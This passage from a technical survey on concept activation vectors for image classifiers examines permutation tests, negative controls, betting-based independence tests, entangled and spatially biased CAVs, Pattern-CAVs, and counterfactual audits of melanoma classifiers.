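Pfau and colleagues found that the t-test underestimates how much meaningless scores vary, and that these scores are not normally distributed. Their permutation test for RCAV builds the null distribution directly:

1. Fit a CAV to the concept examples and compute its class score, S.
2. Shuffle the labels of the same images, so that "striped" now refers to an arbitrary selection of them. Fit a new CAV and compute its class score.
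3. Repeat step 2 many times, for example 500.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as far from zero as S, and divide by the number of shuffles to get p.

They ran the test in five layers spread evenly through the network. Five tests at a threshold of 0.05 have up to a 25% chance of at least one false positive, so they applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests and caps the result at 1.

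The following results are invented, for a two-class network with 500 shuffles per layer. Layer 5 is the last one before the logits.

| Layer | Class score | Shuffled scores at least as extreme, b | p = b/500 | Corrected for five layers | With (b + 1)/501, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 310 | 0.62 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
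| 4 | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score in layer 2 would be significant on its own but not after the correction. In layer 4, no shuffled score is as extreme as the real one, so Pfau and colleagues' formula gives a p-value of zero. The true p-value must be above zero, because a shuffle could by chance reproduce the original labels.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend a p-value of (b + 1)/(m + 1), where m is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffled scores at least as extreme as the real one. If the null hypothesis is true, the real score is one more draw from the null distribution, so it is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that at most b shuffled scores are as extreme is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1). Using this formula changes the conclusion for layer 3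 in the table.

For a single test, the error is small. With 500 shuffles and a threshold of 0.01, the simpler formula gives a false positive rate of 6/501, or 1.2%, instead of 1%. But correcting for multiple tests leaves a p-value of zero unchanged. Among 1,000 irrelevant combinations of concept and layer, about two would get a p-value of zero by chance and still count as significant after correction.

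The better formula also shows when there are too few shuffles. With 500, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, so no result can be significant after a Bonferroni correction for more than 25 tests. The number of shuffles therefore has to grow with the number of layers, and since each layer needs its own shuffles, the worst-case computing time grows with the square of the number of layers. Pfau and colleagues save time by stopping as soon as a result can no longer be significant. With five layers, they stop at the sixth shuffled score as extreme as the real one.

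In a two-class network, the permutation test on the class score can't detect even a very influential concept at layer 5. The head is linear there, so every CAV, real or shuffled, scores 0.5 or −0.5. A summary that accounts for the size of the changes would avoid these ties.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a case in which a test should find no effect. Pfau and colleagues chose two classes of photographs that seemed unrelated to the concepts, great white sharks for textures and aprons for colours, and tested them with GoogLeNet. They counted every significant result as a false positive.

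| Method | Colour for aprons | Colour, corrected | Texture for sharks | Texture, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCAV with permutation test | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| TCAV with t-test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They paired each score with each test for the shark textures, without correcting for multiple tests. The middle row compares the real CAV with vectors drawn at random from the activation space.

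| Test | RCAV score | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The choice of test matters a great deal, since replacing the t-test with the permutation test lowers RCAV's rate by 80 percentage points. The score also seems to matter. Random vectors may be a less strict comparison than CAVs trained on shuffled labels, because random vectors can point in directions in which images hardly differ, whereas those CAVs at least separate real images.

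These percentages rest on very few tests. Pfau and colleagues don't give the number, but three textures in five layers would make 15, and every percentage in the second table is a multiple of 1/15. If so, RCAV's 13% is 2 of 15. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 40% if the tests were independent, but they share one network and one class, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The true sensitivity is also unknown. GoogLeNet might use texture to recognise sharks, in which case some of the "false" positives would be correct. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest an untrained network as an alternative control, since it can't have learned to use any concept. But they note that CAVs in such a network are often less accurate, so a low false positive rate there may not hold for trained networks.

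A test that never found a significant concept would also avoid false positives. Pfau and colleagues repeated two of the original TCAV experiments and still found significant concepts in some layers, but the correct answer is unknown in those experiments too. For example, we don't know whether GoogLeNet uses "zigzag" to recognise zebras.

### Three null hypotheses

"No better than chance" can refer to three different null hypotheses. An analyst can test all of them by shuffling the concept labels, but has to compare a different quantity for each one.

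| Null hypothesis | Quantity to compare with its shuffled values |
|---|---|
| The layer doesn't encode the concept | The classifier's accuracy on new examples |
| The class score is no larger than chance | The class score |
| This input's score is no larger than chance | The score of this input |

The first test doesn't involve the head, so it can't show influence. The second, from Pfau and colleagues, can miss effects on single inputs. In the earlier vehicle example, the effects of water on boats and cars cancel, so RCAV's class score is 0 and its p-value is 1. But if every boat has a score of +3 and shuffled CAVs only give boats scores between -1 and +1, the effect on each boat is highly significant.

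Testing individual inputs requires many more shuffles. For 100 inputs, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0005, and reaching it takes at least 1,999 shuffles, even for the strongest effect. All the inputs can share the same shuffled CAVs, which limits the computation.

A permutation test guarantees its false positive rate only if the labels have no relation to the activations, which is the first null hypothesis. If a layer encodes stripes but the head ignores them, the real CAV still differs systematically from the shuffled ones. A tiny but consistent overlap between the real CAV and the gradient can then produce an extreme score, as with colour in the coloured-bars experiment. This could explain why TCAV's score was significant in 60% of the shark tests even with the permutation test. A significant result therefore shows that the score is unusual for a CAV trained on shuffled labels, but not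 that the network relies on the concept.

### Importance as statistical dependence

Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, define importance without gradients or steps. They measure the amount of a concept in an input as the dot product of the input's activations and a concept vector. The vector can be a CAV or come from a model such as CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so that the word "stripes" gives a vector without any example images. They then test whether the network's output is statistically independent of this amount, in three ways:

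- A concept has global importance if its amount and the output are dependent across all inputs.
- It has global conditional importance if they are still dependent when the amounts of all the other concepts are known.
- It has local conditional importance for one input if fixing the concept at its observed amount changes the distribution of outputs, given the observed amounts of some other concepts.

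Teneggi and Sulam illustrate the difference between the first two with the concept "stick" for the class "dog". Suppose half of all photographs show a tail and paws, and the network predicts "dog" for exactly these. Sticks appear in 40% of them and in 10% of the others. The network then predicts "dog" for 80% of photographs with a stick but only 40% of those without one, so "stick" is globally important. But it isn't conditionally important, because once we know whether a photograph shows a tail and paws, the stick adds no information about the prediction.

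Conditioning can also hide concepts that matter. If two concepts are near-duplicates, such as "striped" and "has stripes", neither adds anything once the other is known, so neither is conditionally important even if the network depends entirely on stripes.

For the local definition, the analyst generates many activation vectors that match the input on the chosen concepts and runs the head on each. In one of Teneggi and Sulam's examples, "fishing" may not matter globally for the class "English springer", a breed of dog, but matters locally for a picture of a dog in water. The result depends on which other concepts the analyst holds fixed, so Teneggi and Sulam average over random selections of those concepts.

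A concept can be globally important under these definitions and still have zero concept sensitivity, even for a linear head. Suppose the output is a₁ and the concept reading is a₂. Moving along a₂ doesn't change the output, so the sensitivity is zero. But if a₁ and a₂ tend to rise together in real images, the output and the concept are dependent, so the concept is globally important.

### Testing by betting

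Teneggi and Sulam test independence with a betting game, a method that Shaer, Maman and Romano (2022), in *Model-X Sequential Testing for Conditional Independence via Testing by Betting*, had used for conditional independence. The analyst starts with 1 unit of toy money and bets against the null hypothesis in every round. After round t, the wealth is

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + vₜκₜ)

where vₜ is the fraction of the wealth at stake and κₜ is the payoff, both between −1 and 1. The analyst has to choose vₜ before seeing the result of the round. If the null hypothesis is true, the average payoff is zero, so no strategy can be expected to make money. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so the analyst can reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level as soon as it does.

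The payoff for global importance comes from swapping concept amounts between two inputs. Suppose one photograph has a stick and a dog score of 0.9, and another has no stick and a score of 0.2. Swapping gives a stick with 0.2 and no stick with 0.9. If sticks and dog scores were independent, the swapped pairs would be just as typical as the real ones. A function ρ, learned only from earlier rounds, measures how much a pair resembles real pairs rather than swapped ones, and the payoff is

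κ = tanh(sum of ρ for the real pairs − sum of ρ for the swapped pairs)

Exchanging the real and swapped pairs reverses the sign of the payoff, so the payoff averages zero under the null hypothesis. For conditional importance, the analyst instead replaces the amount of "stick" with a random draw from photographs that have similar amounts of all the other concepts. This requires a good model of how concepts occur together. If the model is wrong, the game may not be fair and the guarantee no longer holds.

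If the analyst bets 40% of the wealth each round and every payoff is 0.5, the wealth grows by 20% per round and passes 20 after 17 rounds. With payoffs of 0.1, it takes 77 rounds. Real games have losses too, but stronger dependence generally leads to earlier rejection, so Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how soon the test rejects. The analyst can also check the result after every input. Shaer and colleagues explain that doing this with an ordinary p-value, and stopping once it falls below 0.05, would produce too many false positives. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) compares a p-value to a bet chosen with hindsight, which can exaggerate the evidence, so wealth isn't just the inverse of a p-value.

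### Counting digits

Teneggi and Sulam tried the three tests on a network trained to count coloured digits in images, with over 99% accuracy. They generated the images so that the number of green fives depended on the number of blue zeros, and the number of red threes depended on the numbers of green fives and orange threes. They tested which digits were important for the predicted number of red threes.

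The results mostly matched how the images were generated. Blue zeros were globally important, but not once the counts of the other digits were known. Green fives were locally important in images with orange threes and unimportant in images without any, where the number of green fives has no effect on the number of red threes. The conditional test needed a Gaussian kernel. With a linear kernel it almost never rejected the null hypothesis, so a concept can seem unimportant because the test is too weak.

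But a network that counted red threes perfectly and ignored every other digit would give the same results, because the dependence is already in the images. Adding a green five to an image wouldn't change that network's count. Teneggi and Sulam criticise a saliency map for highlighting only the red threes, but for this network the map would correctly show what influences the output. Their tests are useful for checking whether predictions are related to a sensitive attribute, for example, but even a conditional test doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

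They also tested 20 attributes for each of ten animal species with eight models that combine images and text. Testing many concepts produces more false positives, so they raised the wealth required for rejection. For 20 concepts at the 0.05 level, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third about 133. This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are wrong, at or below 5%. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) controls the same rate by comparing concepts with artificial copies.

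In general, the attributes were globally important for the animal predictions, and the conditional test rejected the null hypothesis less often. Half of the attributes tested for each species were ones the animal doesn't have. A significant result for an absent attribute may still be correct, because an attribute that counts against a species is also related to the prediction. A significant global result is therefore not very informative without separate measures of the relation's direction and size.

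## Whether a concept vector represents the concept it is named after

A significance test can show that a score is unusual, but not that the CAV represents the concept the analyst had in mind. If most of the "striped" examples are photographs of animals on grassland, the CAV may point towards grass as well as stripes. Its score for zebras could then be significant because the network uses grass, and the analyst would wrongly report that it uses stripes.

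### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues studied this problem with Elements, a dataset of computer-generated images. Each image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. The classes are combinations of two or three of these properties, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares". A network can't recognise striped triangles just by checking an image for stripes and triangles, because the stripes could be on a different object. The researchers know which properties define each class. The network they trained on the standard version of the dataset reached 99.98% accuracy.

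To see what happens when two concepts occur together, they trained networks on three versions of the dataset:

- In version 1, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
- In version 2, only triangles can be red, but triangles can also have other colours.
- In version 3, all triangles are red and all red objects are triangles.

They then compared the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was not positive in version 1, slightly positive in version 2, and almost as high in version 3 as between two CAVs for the same concept. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled with a second concept if examples of the second concept also have higher readings along the CAV than other inputs. The CAVs for different colours had negative similarities. Each object has only one colour,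 so the CAV for "red" also partly represents "not blue and not green".

The cause of the entanglement isn't entirely clear, because the versions differ in the concept examples as well as in the network's training images. In version 2, every example of "red" shows red triangles, so a CAV could pick up the shape even if the network stored colour and shape separately. Refitting the CAV on the same network with red squares and circles among the examples would help separate the two causes.

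Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores. For the class "striped triangles", only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers in version 1, as they should. In version 2, "red" scored high too. Nicolson and colleagues consider this misleading. They think the network is unlikely to use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles.

But correct classification shows only that the network doesn't need red. It could still treat red as extra evidence for a triangle. Suppose the logit for a striped object is

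4 × (1 if it is a triangle) + 3 × (1 if it is red) − 2

The logit is 5 for a red triangle, 2 for a blue triangle and −2 for a blue square. All the objects in version 2 get the correct sign, even though red adds 3 to the logit. Only a red square, with a logit of 1, would get the wrong sign, and version 2 contains none. Recolouring blue triangles red and measuring the change in the logit would show whether the network uses red. Without such a test, the high score for "red" could be either correct or an artefact of entanglement.

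### Classifiers that rely on the background

Ordinary photographs contain many such associations, and a classifier can be accurate because of them. *Probing the Probes* measured how far this can go in a ResNet-50, using 148 kinds of object. For horses, the procedure was as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier to 50 pictures with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more pictures without horses, and collect those that it wrongly labels as containing one.
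3. Fit a second classifier that uses these false positives in place of the horse pictures.
4. Test both classifiers on new pictures, half of which contain horses.

The ordinary classifiers were right 81% of the time on average. The classifiers trained without any examples of the object reached 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The two CAVs for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room.

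High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents its concept. But the experiment doesn't show that the ordinary CAVs consist mostly of background. A false positive for "horse" might be a cow in a field, which has legs and fur like a horse, as well as grass around it. Some of the similarity between the two CAVs could come from features of horses themselves.

The paper proposes three kinds of measurement that are more direct:

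- **Hard accuracy** is the classifier's accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test picture with a random one.
- **The segmentation score** uses the fact that the classifier's output is a sum of contributions from different positions in the image. The score is the share of the positive contributions that come from inside the object's outline.
- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the concept reading changes when the picture changes but the object remains, for example after a horizontal flip.

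The robustness is 1 minus the average of |v·Δa|/‖Δa‖, where Δa is the change in the activations and v has length one. The table compares three ways of fitting a CAV. The pooled versions use the same weights at every position in the image.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.16 | 0.94 |
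| Logistic regression, pooled | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Difference of means, pooled | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.16 | 0.91 |
| Trained on object outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Trained on object outlines, pooled | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.23 | 0.99 |

With new backgrounds, ordinary classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. The unnatural look of the edited pictures may explain part of the drop, but classifiers trained on outlines lost much less accuracy on the same kind of picture. Training on outlines does not fully solve the problem, because these classifiers tend to learn textures. For "car", they responded to shiny metal, while ordinary classifiers responded to wheels and road. The high segmentation scores of the classifiers trained on outlines are unsurprising, because the score uses the outlines they learned from.

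A high robustness value does not by itself show that a CAV represents its concept. In a layer with 100,000 activations, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given change, so it would score about 0.997 without representing anything. An analyst should therefore use this measure only together with one that tests whether the CAV detects the concept.

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in transformers, which split an image into patches and compute a separate activation vector for each. In a picture of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the vectors for "animal" and "person" gave high readings in the same region, although the picture contained no person. Many patches that showed a concept had readings no higher than those of patches from pictures without it. Only the few highest readings, which they call SuperActivators, reliably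 indicated that the concept was present.

Goldberg and colleagues also used pixel attribution to map which parts of a picture made its activations resemble the concept vector. In one picture, the map for "person" highlighted jars and pans, probably because such objects often appear near people. They then replaced the global vector with the average activations of the patches that had the highest "person" readings in that picture, and the new map concentrated on the person.

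The jars and pans are only one example, but in tests on photographs and essays, the local target matched human annotations at least as well as the global vector did for all nine attribution methods. The local target helps to locate a concept in one input, but it isn't a purer version of the concept, because the average activations of a few patches also contain information about the person's clothes and pose.

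*Concept activation vectors* warns that TCAV scores can also be deliberately manipulated, because a CAV can depend strongly on the choice of negative examples.

### The best classifier can have the wrong direction

A classifier's CAV can be wrong even if the examples contain no misleading associations. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first responds to stripes and brightness, and the second only to brightness. Four pictures have these activations:

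| | Dark | Bright |
|---|---|---|
| **Unstriped** | (1, 1) | (5, 5) |
| **Striped** | (2, 1) | (6, 5) |

Adding stripes always moves the activations by (1, 0), so this is the concept's true direction. But a classifier can't separate the pictures with the first neuron alone, because a bright unstriped picture activates it more than a dark striped one. The classifier has to subtract the brightness, and the boundary with the widest margin has the normal vector (0.71, −0.71). This vector separates the pictures perfectly, but it is 45° away from the concept's true direction.

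The difference of means is (4, 3) − (3, 3) = (1, 0), which is exactly right. As a classifier it is useless here, since a threshold halfway between the two averages gets half the pictures wrong. The two directions also give different concept sensitivities:

| Output | Effect of adding stripes | Sensitivity, difference of means | Sensitivity, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| a₁ + 2a₂ | 1 | 1 | −0.71 |
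| a₂ | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |

In the second row, the classifier's CAV gives the wrong sign. In the third, it assigns an effect to stripes although the output depends only on brightness.

*Navigating Neural Space* proposes Pattern-CAVs to solve this problem. A classifier predicts the concept label from the activations, whereas a Pattern-CAV comes from a regression that predicts the activations from the concept label. If t is the label, the result is

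v = (covariance of the activations with t) / (variance of t)

For yes-or-no concepts, this is the difference of means. Variation that is independent of the concept cancels out on average, so the CAV doesn't have to compensate for it.

Pattern-CAVs also scale correctly when the units of a neuron change. If the neuron's activations become ten times larger, a concept shifts them ten times as far, and the neuron's entry in the Pattern-CAV also becomes ten times larger. In an unpenalised logistic regression, the neuron's weight shrinks to a tenth instead.

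To test the directions in real networks, the researchers made pairs of images with and without a concept by adding timestamps to pictures of skin, brightening X-rays of hands and swapping body parts on computer-generated birds. They took the resulting shift in activations as the true direction, much like the shifts in RCAV's rank-one check. In all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, Pattern-CAVs were closer to these shifts than CAVs from support vector machines were, although the latter separated the examples better. The test somewhat favours Pattern-CAVs, because the average shift over a set of pairs is itself a difference of means. But the shift is a reasonable target for attribution, which is meant to measure what happens when the concept is added.

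Another experiment doesn't depend on this definition of the true direction. The researchers trained VGG16 to use timestamps as a false clue to melanoma, then retrained it with a penalty on sensitivity along the CAV. Its accuracy on images with timestamps was 28% without the penalty, 30% to 37% when the penalty used classifier CAVs, and 69% when it used the Pattern-CAV. In a vision transformer, the Pattern-CAV did only slightly better than a logistic regression CAV, with 73% accuracy compared to 72%.

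The evidence from TCAV scores is weaker. The researchers designed ten classes of birds, each defined by one body part, and measured how far the TCAV score for that part was from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs reached the maximum distance in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while some classifier CAVs fell short. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum. The distance is also the same for scores of 0 and 1, so it would not reveal a CAV with the wrong sign.

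Pattern-CAVs also don't solve the problem of correlated features. If three quarters of the striped examples are bright, but only a quarter of the unstriped ones are, the averages become (5, 4) and (2, 2). Their difference is (3, 2), which points towards brightness as well as stripes. An output that depends only on a₂ would have a sensitivity of 0.55 to "striped". The classifier's CAV is still (0.71, −0.71), so neither method finds the right direction.

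This is consistent with the results in *Probing the Probes*, where differences of means had the lowest hard accuracy and improved little with more examples. If 99 of 100 horse pictures contain grass, the one exception hardly changes the average, while a classifier can use it to learn that grass isn't necessary. It is therefore especially important for a difference of means that other properties are equally common in the positive and negative examples.

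### Stripes on the left

A convolutional layer computes the same features at many positions in the image, and an ordinary CAV has a separate weight for each feature at each position. The CAV can therefore represent "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Suppose one neuron detects stripes on the left and another detects them on the right. If all the examples have their stripes on the left, the CAV is (1, 0). A network that uses only stripes on the right has the gradient (0, 1), so its sensitivity to "stripes" is zero.

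Nicolson and colleagues check for this by measuring the length of the CAV's entries at each position, which they call its spatial norm. When they fitted CAVs to examples with the concept on one side, the norms were large on that side and close to zero in some other regions. With examples spread across the image, the average over many CAVs was uniform. Individual CAVs still had larger norms at some positions, which varied with the random negative examples, so the average can hide the spatial bias of a single CAV.

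An analyst can also compare CAVs for the same concept in different positions to test whether a network treats the concept differently depending on where it appears. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while the scores of the CAVs for the right often didn't differ significantly from those of random CAVs. If position shouldn't matter, the analyst can pool the activations over the image, which forces the CAV to use the same weights everywhere.

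### Disagreement between layers

An analyst usually wants to know whether the network uses a concept, but a CAV belongs to one layer. Let F be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. A vector u in the earlier layer and a vector v in the later one have the same effect if

F(a + u) = F(a) + v for all activations a

Nicolson and colleagues derived when this is possible. F(a + u) − F(a) must equal v for every a, so F must have the same slopes at a + u as at a. F is therefore the sum of a linear function that maps u to v and a function that repeats with period u.

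Common network components violate this condition. For example, some neurons compute max(0, a), which turns negative values into zero. Increasing a by 1 raises the output by 1 if a starts at 2 but doesn't change it if a starts at −2, so no single v matches both cases.

To meet this condition, F only has to be linear in the concept direction and can be nonlinear in others, because a function that is constant in the direction u also counts as periodic. The condition also only matters for activations that the network produces. Nicolson and colleagues therefore tested it in a ResNet-50. They took a small step along the CAV for "striped" in one layer and searched for the vector in the next layer that best reproduced the effect. Even the best vector left an error. The ordinary CAV in that layer had a larger error but still did better than random vectors.

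Two TCAV scores can agree without an exact match, because they depend only on the signs of the sensitivities. For a single input x, the vector J(x)u in the later layer always has the same sensitivity as u, by the chain rule, where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of F at x. But J(x) varies between inputs, while TCAV uses one CAV for all of them.

The scores sometimes contradict each other. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the TCAV score for "cross" was positive in one layer and negative in the next, relative to random CAVs. The positive score is hard to explain, since a cross can't be a square. Yet linear classifiers recognised shapes with over 93% accuracy in both layers, so their accuracy did not indicate a problem.

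To measure how common such contradictions are, Nicolson and colleagues compared each layer's score with the average score of random CAVs. Their consistency score is

|2 × (share of layers with a score above the random average) − 1|

The score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a selection of classes and concepts in the ResNet-50. Eight layers with random directions would average about 0.27, so layers usually agree. However, 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for the ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority.

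Some disagreement between layers may reflect real differences in what they represent. Nicolson and colleagues generated images that had high readings along the CAVs for "car". The images showed box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars for later ones. These CAVs have the same name but represent different things, so there is no reason to expect them to give the same score.

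*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove the disagreement by combining the CAVs from all layers into one. The method compresses each layer's CAV to a common size and trains a small network to align CAVs for the same concept. Another network merges the aligned CAVs into a single vector. A decoder for each layer then turns this vector back into a CAV for that layer, from which the method computes an ordinary TCAV score.

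The TCAV scores became much more uniform across layers. For "dotted" and zebras in GoogLeNet, their standard deviation fell from 0.218 to 0.019. But He and colleagues trained the merging network to minimise this variation, so the result mostly shows that the training worked. The training also keeps the new CAVs close to the originals, but gives this goal only a third of the weight.

Agreement between layers also doesn't show that the merged vector has the right meaning. In MobileNetV2, the new scores for zebras were 0.60 for "striped" and 0.63 for "zigzagged", and they varied little across layers. If "zigzagged" scored high before because its CAV partly represented stripes, the new method made that error more consistent. And if two layers represent different versions of a concept, forcing them to agree hides a difference the analyst would want to know about.

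### Signs of melanoma

Nicolson and colleagues show how these problems can combine, using a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma. They tested clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures (visible blood vessels), and three possible false clues: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature raised accuracy to 60–75%. The scores looked convincing because irregular features tended to count towards melanoma, as doctors would expect, and many scores agreed across layers.

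The CAVs were less convincing. With the new negatives, the CAV for regular vascular structures was more similar to the one for irregular structures than to any other, although the two concepts are opposites. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both CAVs used the same negatives, images without vascular structures. Both may therefore partly represent "has vascular structures". The pattern disappeared with random negatives, but those CAVs were too inaccurate to trust. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of CAVs gives meaningful TCAV scores. A relative CAV, with irregular structures as the negatives for regular ones, would be a more direct way to isolate regularity.

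The false clues were easier to detect, with accuracies of 80–90%. The spatial norms for "dark borders" were high mainly at the top of the image, which suggested that the examples were unbalanced. Randomly flipping the example images made the CAVs more accurate and produced significant scores in more layers, but the norms stayed lopsided. The evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners was weak. For rulers, the results from one layer suggested that they counted towards melanoma, and the results from another suggested that they counted against it. The accuracies of the two CAVs differed by less than one percentage point, so they were no basis for trusting one layer over the other.

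## Comparing concept scores with the effect of changing the concept in the input

When two layers disagree about rulers, as they did in the melanoma network, an analyst can take a skin image, remove the ruler and run the network on both versions. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. If x contains the concept, x′ is the same input without it and F is the network's output, the concept's effect on this input is

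effect(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Goyal and colleagues call the average of these differences over many inputs the causal concept effect. Suppose an editor removes the stripes from three photographs of zebras:

| Picture | Zebra logit with stripes | Zebra logit without stripes | Effect of stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | +5.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | +2.0 |

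Stripes raise the logit by 2 on average, although they lower it for the third picture.

Comparing different photographs with and without stripes would not give the same result, because striped and unstriped photographs also differ in other ways. Goyal and colleagues measured this with their coloured bars. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. Changing a bar's colour had no effect on the network's output, but the average output differed by 0.21 between red and green bars. TCAV gave colour a score of 0.76. In three datasets with a stronger bias, the true effects were 0.39, 0.47 and 0.58, while the TCAV scores were 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00. TCAV scores needn't equal the effects, but here they also varied much less than the effects did.

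### Altered inputs and moved activations

Moving the activations from f(x) to f(x′) would change the output exactly as much as changing the input from x to x′, because the head receives only the activations. Methods such as RCAV instead add the same vector to every input's activations. RCAV's altered-image benchmarks tested whether the resulting scores rank inputs in the same order as the true effects of altering them.

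Both moved activations and altered images can be unnatural. Grant and colleagues even count activations as unnatural if inputs of another class produce them but inputs of the intended class don't.

### When other properties change too

Some concepts can't change alone. For example, turning a green bar red also removes the concept "green". With photographs, the usual difficulty is producing the altered version, so researchers train a generator, a network that creates images with requested concepts. But if bicycles and cars often appear together in the training images, the generator may add a car along with a requested bicycle.

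Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks on a generator. Changing the class itself should have a large effect, and changing a meaningless label assigned by coin flip should have none. Their generator of coloured digits passed both, with effects of 0.152 (the maximum was about 0.2) and 0.003. Passing doesn't prove that a generator changes only one property. The estimate also depends on whether both images in a pair are generated. In one set of bar images with a true effect of 0.39, comparing two generated images gave 0.44, while comparing a real image with a generated one gave 0.04.

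Diffusion models, which create an image by gradually removing random noise, have a further problem. They often use classifier-free guidance, which makes the requested properties more pronounced. At each step, the model predicts the noise with and without the request and combines the two predictions:

guided prediction = prediction without request + ω × (prediction with request − prediction without request)

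An ω above 1 exaggerates everything in the request, including properties that should stay the same. In *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found that asking for a smile could also make a person look older and add glasses. Using a separate ω for the properties that should stay the same greatly reduced these changes.

Sometimes the other changes are intentional. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) builds an explanation from three separate parts: the network, the mapping from concepts to inputs, and a causal model of how the concepts affect one another. Suppose a hiring network scores a CV by work experience alone, with 3 points per level. Changing only the applicant's gender doesn't change the score. But if the causal model assumes that gender affects experience, changing gender might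 also lower experience by one level, which would lower the score by 3. Both results are correct, but only the first shows whether the network responds to gender itself.

### A melanoma audit with known answers

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (November 2026), Rahman, Islam and colleagues tested four attribution methods on classifiers trained to recognise a known concept. The concepts came from a checklist of seven features that doctors look for in magnified images of moles.

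The team trained a diffusion model on skin images, conditioned on seven numbers, one per concept. Experts hadn't labelled these images, so a concept model, A, supplied the numbers. To produce a counterfactual pair, the team raised one number from 0 to 1 and kept the other six, the starting noise and the target colour fixed. The audit's score for a concept is the average change in the classifier's logit across these pairs. Without correction, about 80% of the generator's test images had colours outside the range that covers 99% of real images. Adjusting the starting noise reduced this to 7–13%.

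A second concept model, B, checked what changed in the images. For four concepts, the concept's own number raised B's reading more than any other number did:

- pigment network, a grid of brown lines;
- vascular structures;
- pigmentation, meaning dark blotches;
- regression structures, where part of the mole has faded.

Changing these numbers still changed other concepts. Changing the number for pigmentation raised B's reading for pigmentation by 3.2 standard deviations, but raised its reading for a blue-whitish veil by 7.2. The audit therefore measures the effect of everything that changes with the number.

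The first audit covered seven melanoma classifiers. Six were trained on the ISIC 2020 dataset, using three architectures with two random seeds each. A seed sets the random choices made during training. The team also trained positive controls to detect one concept and a negative control on shuffled melanoma labels.

The first two positive controls learned to separate images in the top quarter of readings for pigmentation or veil from those in the bottom quarter. The audit recovered pigmentation but not veil. Almost no images contained a veil, so the two veil groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil. They differed by 1.22 in vascular structures, so the control had probably learned to separate them by blood vessels, and the audit's finding of blood vessels may have been correct. TCAV passed this control, but its concept examples came from the same misleading labels.

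The team then built matched controls for the four concepts above. They paired each image that had a high reading for the target concept with one that had a low reading for it but similar readings for the other six. Each concept had four controls: three ResNet-50s and one vision transformer. Another set used labels from B, because A had supplied both the original labels and the generator's numbers.

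The team wrote each rule into the code before the run that tested it, but didn't register the rules externally. For rules 1 to 4, a control passed if its target had the largest positive and significant effect in at least three of four sets of generated images.

| Rule | Requirement | When the team fixed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both original positive controls pass, and the negative control's largest effect is below a quarter of the melanoma classifiers' median | Before the first audit | Failed on veil |
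| 2 and 3 | Matched controls pass, at least three of four per concept | After rule 1 failed | 16 of 16 passed |
| 4 | The same, with labels from B | After rules 2 and 3 were met | 12 of 12 passed, with too few pairs to test regression structures |
| 5 | The melanoma classifiers' average effect, adjusted for scale, exceeds the 95th percentile of 18 shuffled-label classifiers | Before the third run | Met for all four concepts except pigment network |
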